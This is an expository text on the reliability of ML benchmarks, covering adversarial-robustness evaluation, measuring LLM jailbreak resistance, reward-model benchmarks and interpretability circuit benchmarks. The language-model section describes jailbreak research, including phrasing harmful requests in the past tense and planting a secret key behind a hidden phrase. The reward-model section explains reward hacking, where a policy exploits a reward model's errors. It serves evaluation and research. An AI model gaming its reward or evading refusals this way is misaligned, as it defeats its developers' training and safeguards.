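A defense could still look strong in 2018 because its creators had tested it badly. An attack has settings, such as the step size η, and researchers who are testing their own defense have little reason to search hard for the settings that defeat it. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove this choice. It combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

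- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the standard measure of error
- a second version that uses a measure unaffected by multiplying all the scores by a constant
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose that a classifier labels five unaltered images correctly and the attacks then have these results:

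| Image | PGD, standard error | PGD, second measure | FAB | Square Attack | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | fails | fails | fails | yes |
| 2 | succeeds | fails | fails | fails | no |
| 3 | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | no |
| 4 | fails | fails | fails | fails | yes |
| 5 | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails | no |

Run separately, the four attacks would give robust accuracies of 60%, 80%, 80% and 100%. Together they would give 40%, because they succeed on different images. The combined figure can never be higher than the lowest of the four. For one real CIFAR-10 model, the separate attacks gave 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, and the combination gave 29.35%. The model's creators had reported 58.6%.

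Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, none of which had random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used an attack that took much more computation.

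The order of the models also changed, so anyone who had relied on the published scores in 2019 would have been misled about which methods worked best. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the model with the highest published score fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and ranked seventeenth. The model that came first scored 59.53%, down from a published 62.5%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its organizers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the figures creators report, and they invite others to submit stronger attacks on any entry. They also exclude three kinds of model that AutoAttack can't test reliably: those whose gradients are zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. These exclusions make the ranking more dependable but may leave out some good defenses.

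A model can satisfy the rules and still have an inflated score. One such model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4% but scored 18.50% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, a warning sign. They restarted Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when it detects this pattern.

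For ordinary adversarial training, the scores look much more stable. The best three CIFAR-10 entries in the RobustBench paper lost at most 0.06 points when their creators added another strong attack. Researchers have tried to break these models for years and gained very little, though all known attacks could be missing the same weakness. Even a paper that questioned the benchmark, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), described it as widely recognized.

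Any fixed set of attacks still tends to overstate the strength of defenses, since a new design may defeat those attacks without being robust. Masking also remains a problem. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a defense that includes an abrupt choice between labels, and warns that this makes standard gradient attacks fail. Wang therefore designed a new test that also attacks several stand-in models. This is more careful than many of the papers from 2018, but the same person still designed both the defense and the test.

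### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026 with that of ordinary models on unaltered images. RobustBench divides the adversarially trained models into four tracks. Three limit how much each pixel value can change, and one limits the overall size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

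| Track | Models | Robust accuracy of top model | Its accuracy on unaltered images | Average shortfall against best ordinary model | Average shortfall against same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
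| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

Progress on the first track is easy to follow. Under AutoAttack on the same images, the model that Madry and colleagues trained in 2018 scores 44.04%, the best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 survey scored 59.53%, the leader in March 2021 scored 66.58%, and the current leader, from 2024, scores 75.28%. Interpretability has no comparable series of scores from one test applied to work from each stage of the field's history.

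The shortfalls are the accuracy that models lose in becoming robust. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right, 5.9 points more than the most robust one. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy on unaltered images but not what an ordinary model would achieve, so readers can't work out the loss from the leaderboard alone. Bunzel's comparisons by architecture are approximate because about half of them use a related network whose accuracy was already known.

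The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Wang still reports results on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, so researchers have not abandoned the measure, but a leaderboard with no entries from the past two years is little help in judging recent progress. Interest may have moved to language models, or setting a new record may now cost more than most university groups can afford.

### What the gains consist of

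A higher place on the leaderboard doesn't always mean a better defense. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, point out that the top entries differ in architecture, length of training and data. Some train on hundreds of millions of artificially generated images, so many that the training images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the score.

Pan and Yao retrained more than twenty methods under equal conditions, with the same small network for each dataset and no extra images. They mainly compared forms of adversarial training that need little compute, so the experiment doesn't cover the methods at the top of RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, at least eight methods scored between 49% and 50.5% under AutoAttack. Standard adversarial training scored 44.33% on its own and 50.49% with averaged weights, a simple addition that smooths out the later stages of training. This routine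 addition therefore changed the score more than switching between most of the methods did.

This weakens robust accuracy more as a measure of methods than as a measure of models, because a classifier that became robust through extra data is still robust. Deciding which method to build on requires a controlled comparison, which researchers can run because they agree on how to score the result.

Robust accuracy also covers a narrow set of threats. An attacker who wants to fool a camera can put a sticker on an object and need not keep each pixel's change within 8/255. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that defenses with good scores against small pixel changes may fail against simple changes in color or weather. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports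 that leading CIFAR-10 models did 23.5 points worse against the most damaging type of change than on average across types. It also summarizes an earlier benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, in which accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing.

Some evidence suggests that the score reflects more than resistance to one kind of attack. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy were usually also more accurate on blurred or noisy images and on photographs from other sources. But training models to resist small per-pixel changes made them worse at recognizing when an image belonged to none of their categories.

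### Language models

Robustness researchers have had much more trouble measuring progress on language models, where they usually aim to prevent "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to produce harmful text it was trained to refuse. Schwinn and colleagues argue that each part of the definition that worked for images contributes to the trouble.

For language models, the set Δ has no natural limit, because an attacker can send any text. With photographs, Δ can be limited to small changes that leave the label the same. Researchers also disagree about what counts as failure, since people differ over which answers are harmful and some answers are neither refusals nor useful to the attacker. Most researchers use another language model as the judge, but Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which such judges were often only slightly better than chance. Some benchmarks also count copying protected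 text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score may then reflect a different aim in training instead of a weak defense.

The search for counterexamples is less reliable too. Text consists of separate words and symbols, so an attacker can't adjust it gradually by following a gradient. Schwinn and colleagues reported in February 2025 that skilled people still beat automatic attacks, which often failed even on models with no special defense. On images, researchers could check an attack by removing all limits on how much it changed the image and seeing whether it always succeeded. That check doesn't work if the attack fails even without limits.

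Attacks on language models have been improving. Talluri's review describes one that raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%, so the earlier figure had greatly exaggerated the model's robustness. Shared benchmarks such as HarmBench, which tests 18 attack methods on 33 models, make comparisons easier, but someone still has to decide which answers are harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend that researchers work on narrower problems with clear answers. For example, they could test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect without much judgment. They could also train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a hidden phrase, then see whether an attack can extract the key. Researchers would know in advance that a successful input exists, so a failure would show a weakness in the attack. The ground truth here is planted, so, as with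 planted circuits, the test may not be realistic. Schwinn and colleagues accept that simplified problems could mislead, since real attackers face whole systems with filters and monitoring. People found that they could jailbreak most leading models by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that automatic attacks had missed.

### Why researchers could agree

Robustness researchers agree that permitted changes to an input refute a defense if they make the classifier err. Athalye and colleagues could therefore overturn published results without persuading anyone to accept a new theory.

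Researchers already had a precise condition when they published the figures that AutoAttack later corrected. To get reliable scores, they also needed attacks that work without expert tuning and a leaderboard that excludes models they can't test. This gives some support to those who think interpretability's benchmarks are merely unfinished, because a field can publish bad scores for years and then repair them. But robustness researchers could prove a score wrong with a successful attack.

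The experience with language models suggests that interpretability's lack of agreed metrics isn't due only to the field's youth and weak incentives. Robustness researchers had years of experience when they began working on language models, but they still lost their agreed measure when they could no longer specify exactly what an attacker may change and what counts as a failure. Interpretability researchers have never had an equivalent of either specification.

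Robustness researchers can trust their robust accuracy scores, but these scores measure only a small part of what people mean by a reliable model. Researchers settled on small pixel changes largely because they could define and check them, and few people outside the field would name such changes as their main worry. To that extent, critics are right that the contrast with interpretability is overstated.

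## How firm the scores for reward models are

Developers use reward models to improve other models, so a reward model's benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how good those models become. Researchers can test this by training a language model with each of several reward models and comparing the results. The experiments so far suggest that the score predicts results well for one use of reward models and poorly for another.

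### Turning preferences into a number

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. They then train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the standard training method, which uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If two responses receive the rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

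exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Training minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(r₋ − r₊)), where r₊ is the reward for the preferred response and r₋ the reward for the other one. If the preferred response gets 2 and the other gets 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the penalty 1.31, so training would change the weights more. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same results as 2 and 1, because only the difference matters.

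Pairwise accuracy ignores the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses. A pair counts as correct whether the model scores the better response higher by 1 or by 0.001.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. The language model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer adjusts the language model's weights so that it writes responses with higher rewards, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Researchers call the model in training the policy. RLHF maximizes

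average reward − λ · (distance from the starting model),

where the second term discourages the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as.

### What counts as the right answer

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, so a reward model that guesses gets 50%. Most of the material comes from existing tests of chat, mathematics, programming and safety. In the programming pairs, the chosen response is working code and the rejected one contains a bug.

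Lambert and colleagues picked pairs like these because people disagree so much about ordinary ones. They report that reward models can't score much above 60 to 70% on older test sets made from recorded human choices, because the annotators contradict one another. RewardBench's main score still included some of those sets at half weight, but the rest of its answer key is more like an exam's than a survey of preferences.

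*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. In five of its six parts, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%.

| Part | Prompts | Fault in the wrong responses | How the creators checked |
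|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Errors of fact | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested the rule |
| Math | 183 | A wrong result | Majority vote among models, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Wrongly complying with a request | A language model with written criteria, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a different question | They checked the method, not each item |
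| Ties | 102 | A wrong answer where several are right | By hand |

The final score is an unweighted average of the six parts, so the 102 prompts in Ties together count as much as the 495 in Focus.

This answer key is firm where a program or a calculation can check the answer. It is less firm for facts. The creators discarded about 30% of the factual items because two language models disagreed on them, but the two can also agree on a wrong answer. The safety items depend on judgment. For example, one asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the only answer marked right is a refusal, which many people would dispute. Malik and colleagues left out several categories of request because people disagree about how a model should respond. This made the score more dependable, but it covers less of what people care about, as with small pixel changes in robustness.

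Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, instead tested only differences in personal preference. For each of 2,830 questions, they had a language model write one response that met a particular user's criteria and one that deliberately ignored them. Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, responses written to meet them averaged over 4.8 and the others under 1.5, while both kinds scored above 4.2 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

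The best reward model scored 75.94% in its best subject area, but this figure is hard to interpret. In the main test, Ma and colleagues gave the reward models no information about the user, since most aren't trained to use it. A model could therefore do better than chance only when the user's tastes matched most people's or when the chosen response was better in general. The annotators did rate the rejected responses about half a point lower for helpfulness.

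### Standings and signs of saturation

The best reward model in the RewardBench paper scored 89.0 overall in 2024, and one model already judged 99.4% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, which restored some room for improvement. The top model in the June 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1, ahead of much larger models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. It scored 98.4 on Focus but 66.3 on precise instructions, so only some parts of the test still left it much room to improve.

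In early 2026, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. Scores ranged from 82.7 to 93.4% on RewardBench 2, from 72.5 to 79.9% on HelpSteer3, which records human judgments, and from 60.4 to 69.8% on a set of votes by chatbot users. The last range looks much like the ceiling Lambert and colleagues attributed to disagreement between annotators.

Those RewardBench 2 figures aren't comparable with the previous year's 84.1 because Lai and colleagues split each group of four responses into three pairs and dropped Ties. A model that gets 90% of such pairs right would pick the best of four only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) keeps the groups of four but drops Ties and sets aside 500 prompts to develop its method. Researchers therefore report at least three different quantities as RewardBench 2 scores.

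Malik and colleagues compared 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97, and scores on RewardBench 2 and the chatbot users' votes had a correlation of 0.89. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no such relation.) However, three of the 17 models were deliberately made bad by training them on reversed preferences, and two of these came far behind all the others on each of these tests, which raises the correlations. Without the three, the correlations calculated from the published figures are about 0.90 and 0.57. The ranking of the other 14 models was therefore fairly stable between the two tests of checked answers, but much less stable between checked answers and people's votes.

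Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' models than for the team's own. They suggest that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

### Predicting the quality of the trained model

Scores on RewardBench 2 predict well how reward models perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, then had 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. The researchers used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that there was little left to choose between.

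For PPO, they trained the same language model with each of the 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine tests. The language model's average before PPO training was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin and kind of prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
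| Different origin or kind of prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark was useful for identifying very bad reward models, but for little else. Among the nine in the top row, reward models whose benchmark scores differed by 19 points produced trained models that differed by only about one point. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, raised the policy only from 54.1 to 54.5, although it was the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses. It was built from a different version of Llama than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own model, instead of using the leading reward model itself.

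Over all 17 reward models, these results give a correlation of about 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result. Without the three models with reversed preferences, it is about −0.72. Someone could report either figure as the benchmark's predictive power, so such a correlation means little without a list of the models included. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported a negative correlation for the original RewardBench among top models.

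Lai and colleagues found a more severe failure in generative reward models, which write out a comparison of two responses before naming the better one. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were almost equally accurate, scoring 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, with a similar gap on RewardBench 2. The researchers used each to train the same small language model. The trained model's rewards rose steadily in both cases, but its performance on independent tests improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

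RRM-32B may often be right for bad reasons. For example, when a user says that a presentation went terribly, the better response is sympathetic, but a reward model might prefer it because it contains a bulleted list. In a test for this problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair of responses and judged whether the reward model's explanation named the same decisive point. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

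A stricter score counts a choice only if both the verdict and the explanation are right. On HelpSteer3, this score correlated with the trained models' average performance at 0.947, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. The pattern was the same on the other two benchmarks.

These correlations appear to rest on only seven reward models, four of which Lai and colleagues trained themselves. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.366 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Much of the contrast also comes from the collapse under RRM-32B. For the other six models, the published results give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score, which is hardly a difference. The stricter score may still prove better, but the evidence for it so far comes mainly from that one failure. Gemini 3 Pro's judgments also need more checking, because Lai and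 colleagues compared them with human judgments on only 53 examples, though the two mostly agreed.

Ma and colleagues likewise report that their benchmark predicts results in best-of-N sampling and PPO better than earlier benchmarks do. They judged those results by users' personal criteria, the same kind they had used to build the benchmark. One would expect a closer match from that design, and it doesn't mean the benchmark would predict success at mathematics or coding.

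RLHF can also affect skills that a reward benchmark doesn't cover. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two language models at Nvidia in five stages of reinforcement learning, with RLHF first and mathematics and programming later. They found that RLHF not only matched the models to people's preferences but also substantially improved their reasoning, partly by making them less wordy. The smaller model's score on ArenaHard, a test of alignment, rose by 17.9 points to 87.9 over all five stages, not from RLHF alone. Lai and colleagues saw reasoning get worse in one of their runs, where a policy's score on a mathematics competition fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

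### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, while RLHF searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. Suppose a reward model gets 95 of 100 test pairs right and errs only when the worse response is full of bulleted lists. A policy trained on its scores gets high rewards for such lists, so it writes more of them, until the reward model's rare mistake affects most of the policy's responses. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. The policy's rewards keep rising while its real quality stalls or falls, as happened with RRM-32B. Developers often limit this by stopping training after a few passes through the prompts.

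A reward model can also fail without making any mistakes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that a policy learns slowly when the reward has low variance over the responses it tends to write, meaning that they all get nearly the same reward.

Take a policy that gives one of four responses to a question, and two reward models called Wide and Flat:

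| Response | How often the policy gives it | Reward from Wide | Reward from Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 33% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Correct but rambling | 33% | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Wrong | 33% | −0.6 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | 1% | −1.0 | −1.00 |

Wide and Flat both order all six pairs of the four responses correctly, so no accuracy benchmark built from these responses could tell them apart. Both also use the full range of scores from −1 to 1. But the variance of the scores is about 0.44 for Wide and 0.04 for Flat, and nearly all of Flat's variance comes from gibberish that the policy hardly ever writes.

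In the simplest case, where the policy stores a separate score for each response, a training step changes each score in proportion to

(how often the policy gives the response) × (its reward − the average reward).

The clear response therefore gains on the wrong one by 0.33 × 1.6 = 0.528 times the step size with Wide, and by 0.33 × 0.04 = 0.0132 times the step size with Flat. The policy initially learns to prefer the right answer 40 times as fast with Wide as with Flat.

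Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum rises tenfold. For the simple kind of policy in the example, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misranks almost every pair is fast. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others.

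Their small experiments on real language models support this. They compared six reward models, including one they made perfectly accurate but flat. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in the policy had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the flat model, which they included to make the point. They acknowledge that other sets of reward models can give a different relation.

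Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because it is calculated over the policy's outputs. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and the best one depended on the policy. A single ranking, such as a leaderboard, can't show this dependence. The reward model with the highest variance was also inaccurate, and it raised the policies' rewards the most but did not improve the policies the most.

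For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the responses matters. This helps explain why Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation for best-of-N and a weak one for PPO.

### Checking a score against its purpose

Reward-model scores are less firm than robust accuracy in one respect. A single altered image can refute a robustness claim, but to find out that a reward model produces bad policies, researchers have to train a policy with it. That takes far more compute, which explains why the studies cover only 17, seven and six reward models.

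Researchers also have to decide how to measure the trained policy. Malik and colleagues averaged nine benchmarks, each of them flawed, and any correlation between such tests may partly reflect general capability. Razin and colleagues couldn't afford human judges, so they treated another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. ArmoRM was the top model in the original RewardBench paper. A policy that scores well with ArmoRM might still not satisfy people.

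Still, reward-modeling researchers agree on what a reward model is for. When accuracy failed to predict the results of RLHF, they saw the failure in the trained policies and could propose corrections, such as matching the reward model to the policy, measuring variance or checking explanations. They can test each correction by training more policies. Interpretability researchers can also compare a proxy, such as an SAE's reconstruction error, with results on a practical task, but they don't agree that the purpose of an explanation is to improve those results. A researcher who wants a true account of a network can accept that an SAE did badly on the task and still deny that its features are wrong.

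## Testing circuit-finding methods with and without a known answer

Researchers can test a circuit-finding method on networks with planted circuits, or measure the faithfulness of the circuits it finds in ordinary networks. Both kinds of test now have public benchmarks, and one of these benchmarks includes the Mary task both in a network with a planted circuit and in ordinary language models.

### Compiling a program into weights

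*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position.

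One of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the right outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, with one node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
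3. Translate the operations into network parts. Those that treat each position separately become MLPs, and those that combine positions become attention heads.
4. Assign the parts to layers so that each one comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own section of the residual stream.
6. Write out the weights.

The finished network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running fraction. One MLP layer computes the marks, and the attention head after it averages them. Two more layers do nothing and exist only because attention and MLP layers come in pairs.

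When a network is compiled from a program, researchers can check an explanation of the network against that program. But compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own space, whereas trained networks often store many concepts in the same numbers. A method could do well on compiled networks because they are so tidy.

### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

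Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* to provide networks with known circuits but more ordinary weights. They assign each step of a program to a component of a new transformer, then train the transformer using the same kind of swap as in activation patching.

Suppose the network reads "xacx" and the trainer replaces the values in the component assigned to the marks with the values it has for "aaax", which should be 0, 0, 0 and 1. A network that follows the program must then output 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, although its input still contains two x's. If it outputs anything else, training adjusts the weights.

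An earlier version of this training intervened only on components with an assigned step. A network could then pass every test while its other components also influenced the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap values in the unassigned components too, and penalize any change that results. They minimize a weighted sum of three errors:

error on the task + error after swaps inside the circuit + error after swaps outside it.

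The 16 main networks were trained until every swap gave the required output on held-out inputs. Of the 86 networks in the full collection, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the Mary circuit.

Gupta and colleagues checked their planted circuits with other interventions. When they replaced a component's values with their average, only components inside the circuits mattered. When they replaced the values with zeros, some components outside the circuits mattered too. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeros an unreliable test. So even a planted answer can depend on the intervention researchers used to plant it.

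The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of small networks trained normally on the same tasks. The effects of removing components are also closer to those in normally trained networks than they are in compiled networks. But each network contains a single algorithm, while a language model has to do many things with the same weights, so the dilemma about realism remains, though it is milder than with Tracr.

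### Grading against a planted circuit

When researchers know the circuit, they can grade a method as they would a classifier. If the planted circuit has 10 connections and a method returns 8, of which 6 are right, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%.

Most methods give every connection an importance score, so how many connections they return depends on a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random connection from the circuit scores higher than a random connection from outside it. If two circuit connections score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC is therefore a kind of pairwise accuracy, like that used for reward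 models, except that the right order is determined by a planted circuit instead of a person's preference.

Gupta and colleagues used AUROC to compare five methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC tests connections by cutting them one at a time, and keeps those that affect the output. Two versions of subnetwork probing train a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points.

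ACDC clearly did better than the version of subnetwork probing that masks whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits found by hand, had shown little difference between the two. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically tied, and ordinary EAP did poorly. The planted circuits allowed a firmer ranking than researchers had before.

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" because they expect that a method that fails on these small networks won't work on the largest language models. This assumes that planted networks are easier in every respect, but they found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfection. Small gradients would handicap EAP, which relies on gradients, for a reason unrelated to how it performs on ordinary networks. A failure on planted circuits is good evidence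 against a method only if researchers can rule out such side effects of the planting.

### Explaining a circuit as well as locating it

A list of the right components doesn't explain what they do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues released a benchmark for this explanation step in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026). They used the original programs behind 84 InterpBench networks to label the role of each of the 163 components in the networks' circuits. An agent (a language model that can write and run code) receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It must choose one of five roles for each component, describe what the component does, and say what task the network performs.

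Their agent works on one component at a time. It inspects the activations, proposes a hypothesis, designs an intervention to test it and starts again if the result refutes it. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models:

| Language model | Correct role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
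| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores overstate how well the agents did, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role and an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best agent scored only 0.59 on them. The circuits average only about two components each.

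Two language models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. On a sample of ten tasks, these grades agreed well with grades from two people. The stronger agents usually started from reasonable hypotheses and went wrong later, when they had to design a test or get its code to run.

Khan and colleagues left out the Mary task because an agent might recite the published circuit from memory. They did test one ordinary network, Llama-3-8B, on adding three numbers. With Claude, the agent correctly described eight of ten components, and with GPT-5.4 it got six right and three partly right. The answer key was an earlier analysis by other researchers, so a disagreement could mean that either the agent or the earlier analysis was wrong.

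### MIB and its two circuit scores

The benchmark behind the 2025 competition, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mostly tests methods on ordinary networks. It includes the Mary sentences and two-digit arithmetic because interpretability researchers had studied them so much, and it adds school science questions and simple multiple-choice questions about colors because researchers had hardly studied those. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the Mary sentences right but only 6% of the color questions, so it has no skill on that second task for a method to explain.

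Entrants develop their methods on public data and upload the resulting circuits, which the organizers score on a private test set. For the Mary task, this set has names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a circuit that works only for the public names will score worse. Each sentence comes with fixed variants that supply the replacement values, because the choice of variant can change what a circuit has to explain.

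Let m be the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the variant's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(whole network) − m(empty)),

where "empty" means that every component has its value from the variant. Suppose that the whole network scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", and that "John" leads by 4 points when everything is overwritten. If the circuit alone keeps "Mary" ahead by 2 points, then f = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

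Faithfulness can exceed 1. Some heads in GPT-2 lower the correct name's score, so a circuit without them may favor "Mary" more strongly than the whole network does. That is good if the aim is to find the parts that help with the task, but bad if the aim is to describe everything the network does. Researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for both aims, so Mueller and colleagues defined a separate score for each. Both use circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of the network's connections that the circuit includes:

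CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k from 0 to 1.

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. In practice one measures f at a few sizes and joins the points with straight lines, a calculation known as the trapezoidal rule. Take two methods:

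| Share of connections | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The areas under the curves are

CPR of A = 0.5 × (0 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1)/2 = 0.85

CPR of B = 0.5 × (0 + 0.9)/2 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.70.

At the three sizes, A's distance from 1 is 1, 0.2 and 0, and B's is 1, 0.1 and 0. Therefore

CMD of A = 0.5 × (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.35

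CMD of B = 0.5 × (1 + 0.1)/2 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.30.

Method A scores better on CPR and method B scores better on CMD, so anyone ranking them must first decide what a circuit is for.

MIB uses ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Because both scores are areas over k, the range from half the connections to all of them counts for half the score, and sizes up to a tenth count for only a tenth. This weighting is odd, since people usually want circuits small enough to study. It also explains why random circuits get a CMD of about 0.75. They recover almost nothing at half the connections and everything at the full size, which adds 0.5 from the lower half of the range and 0.25 from the upper half.

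### What MIB and its competition found

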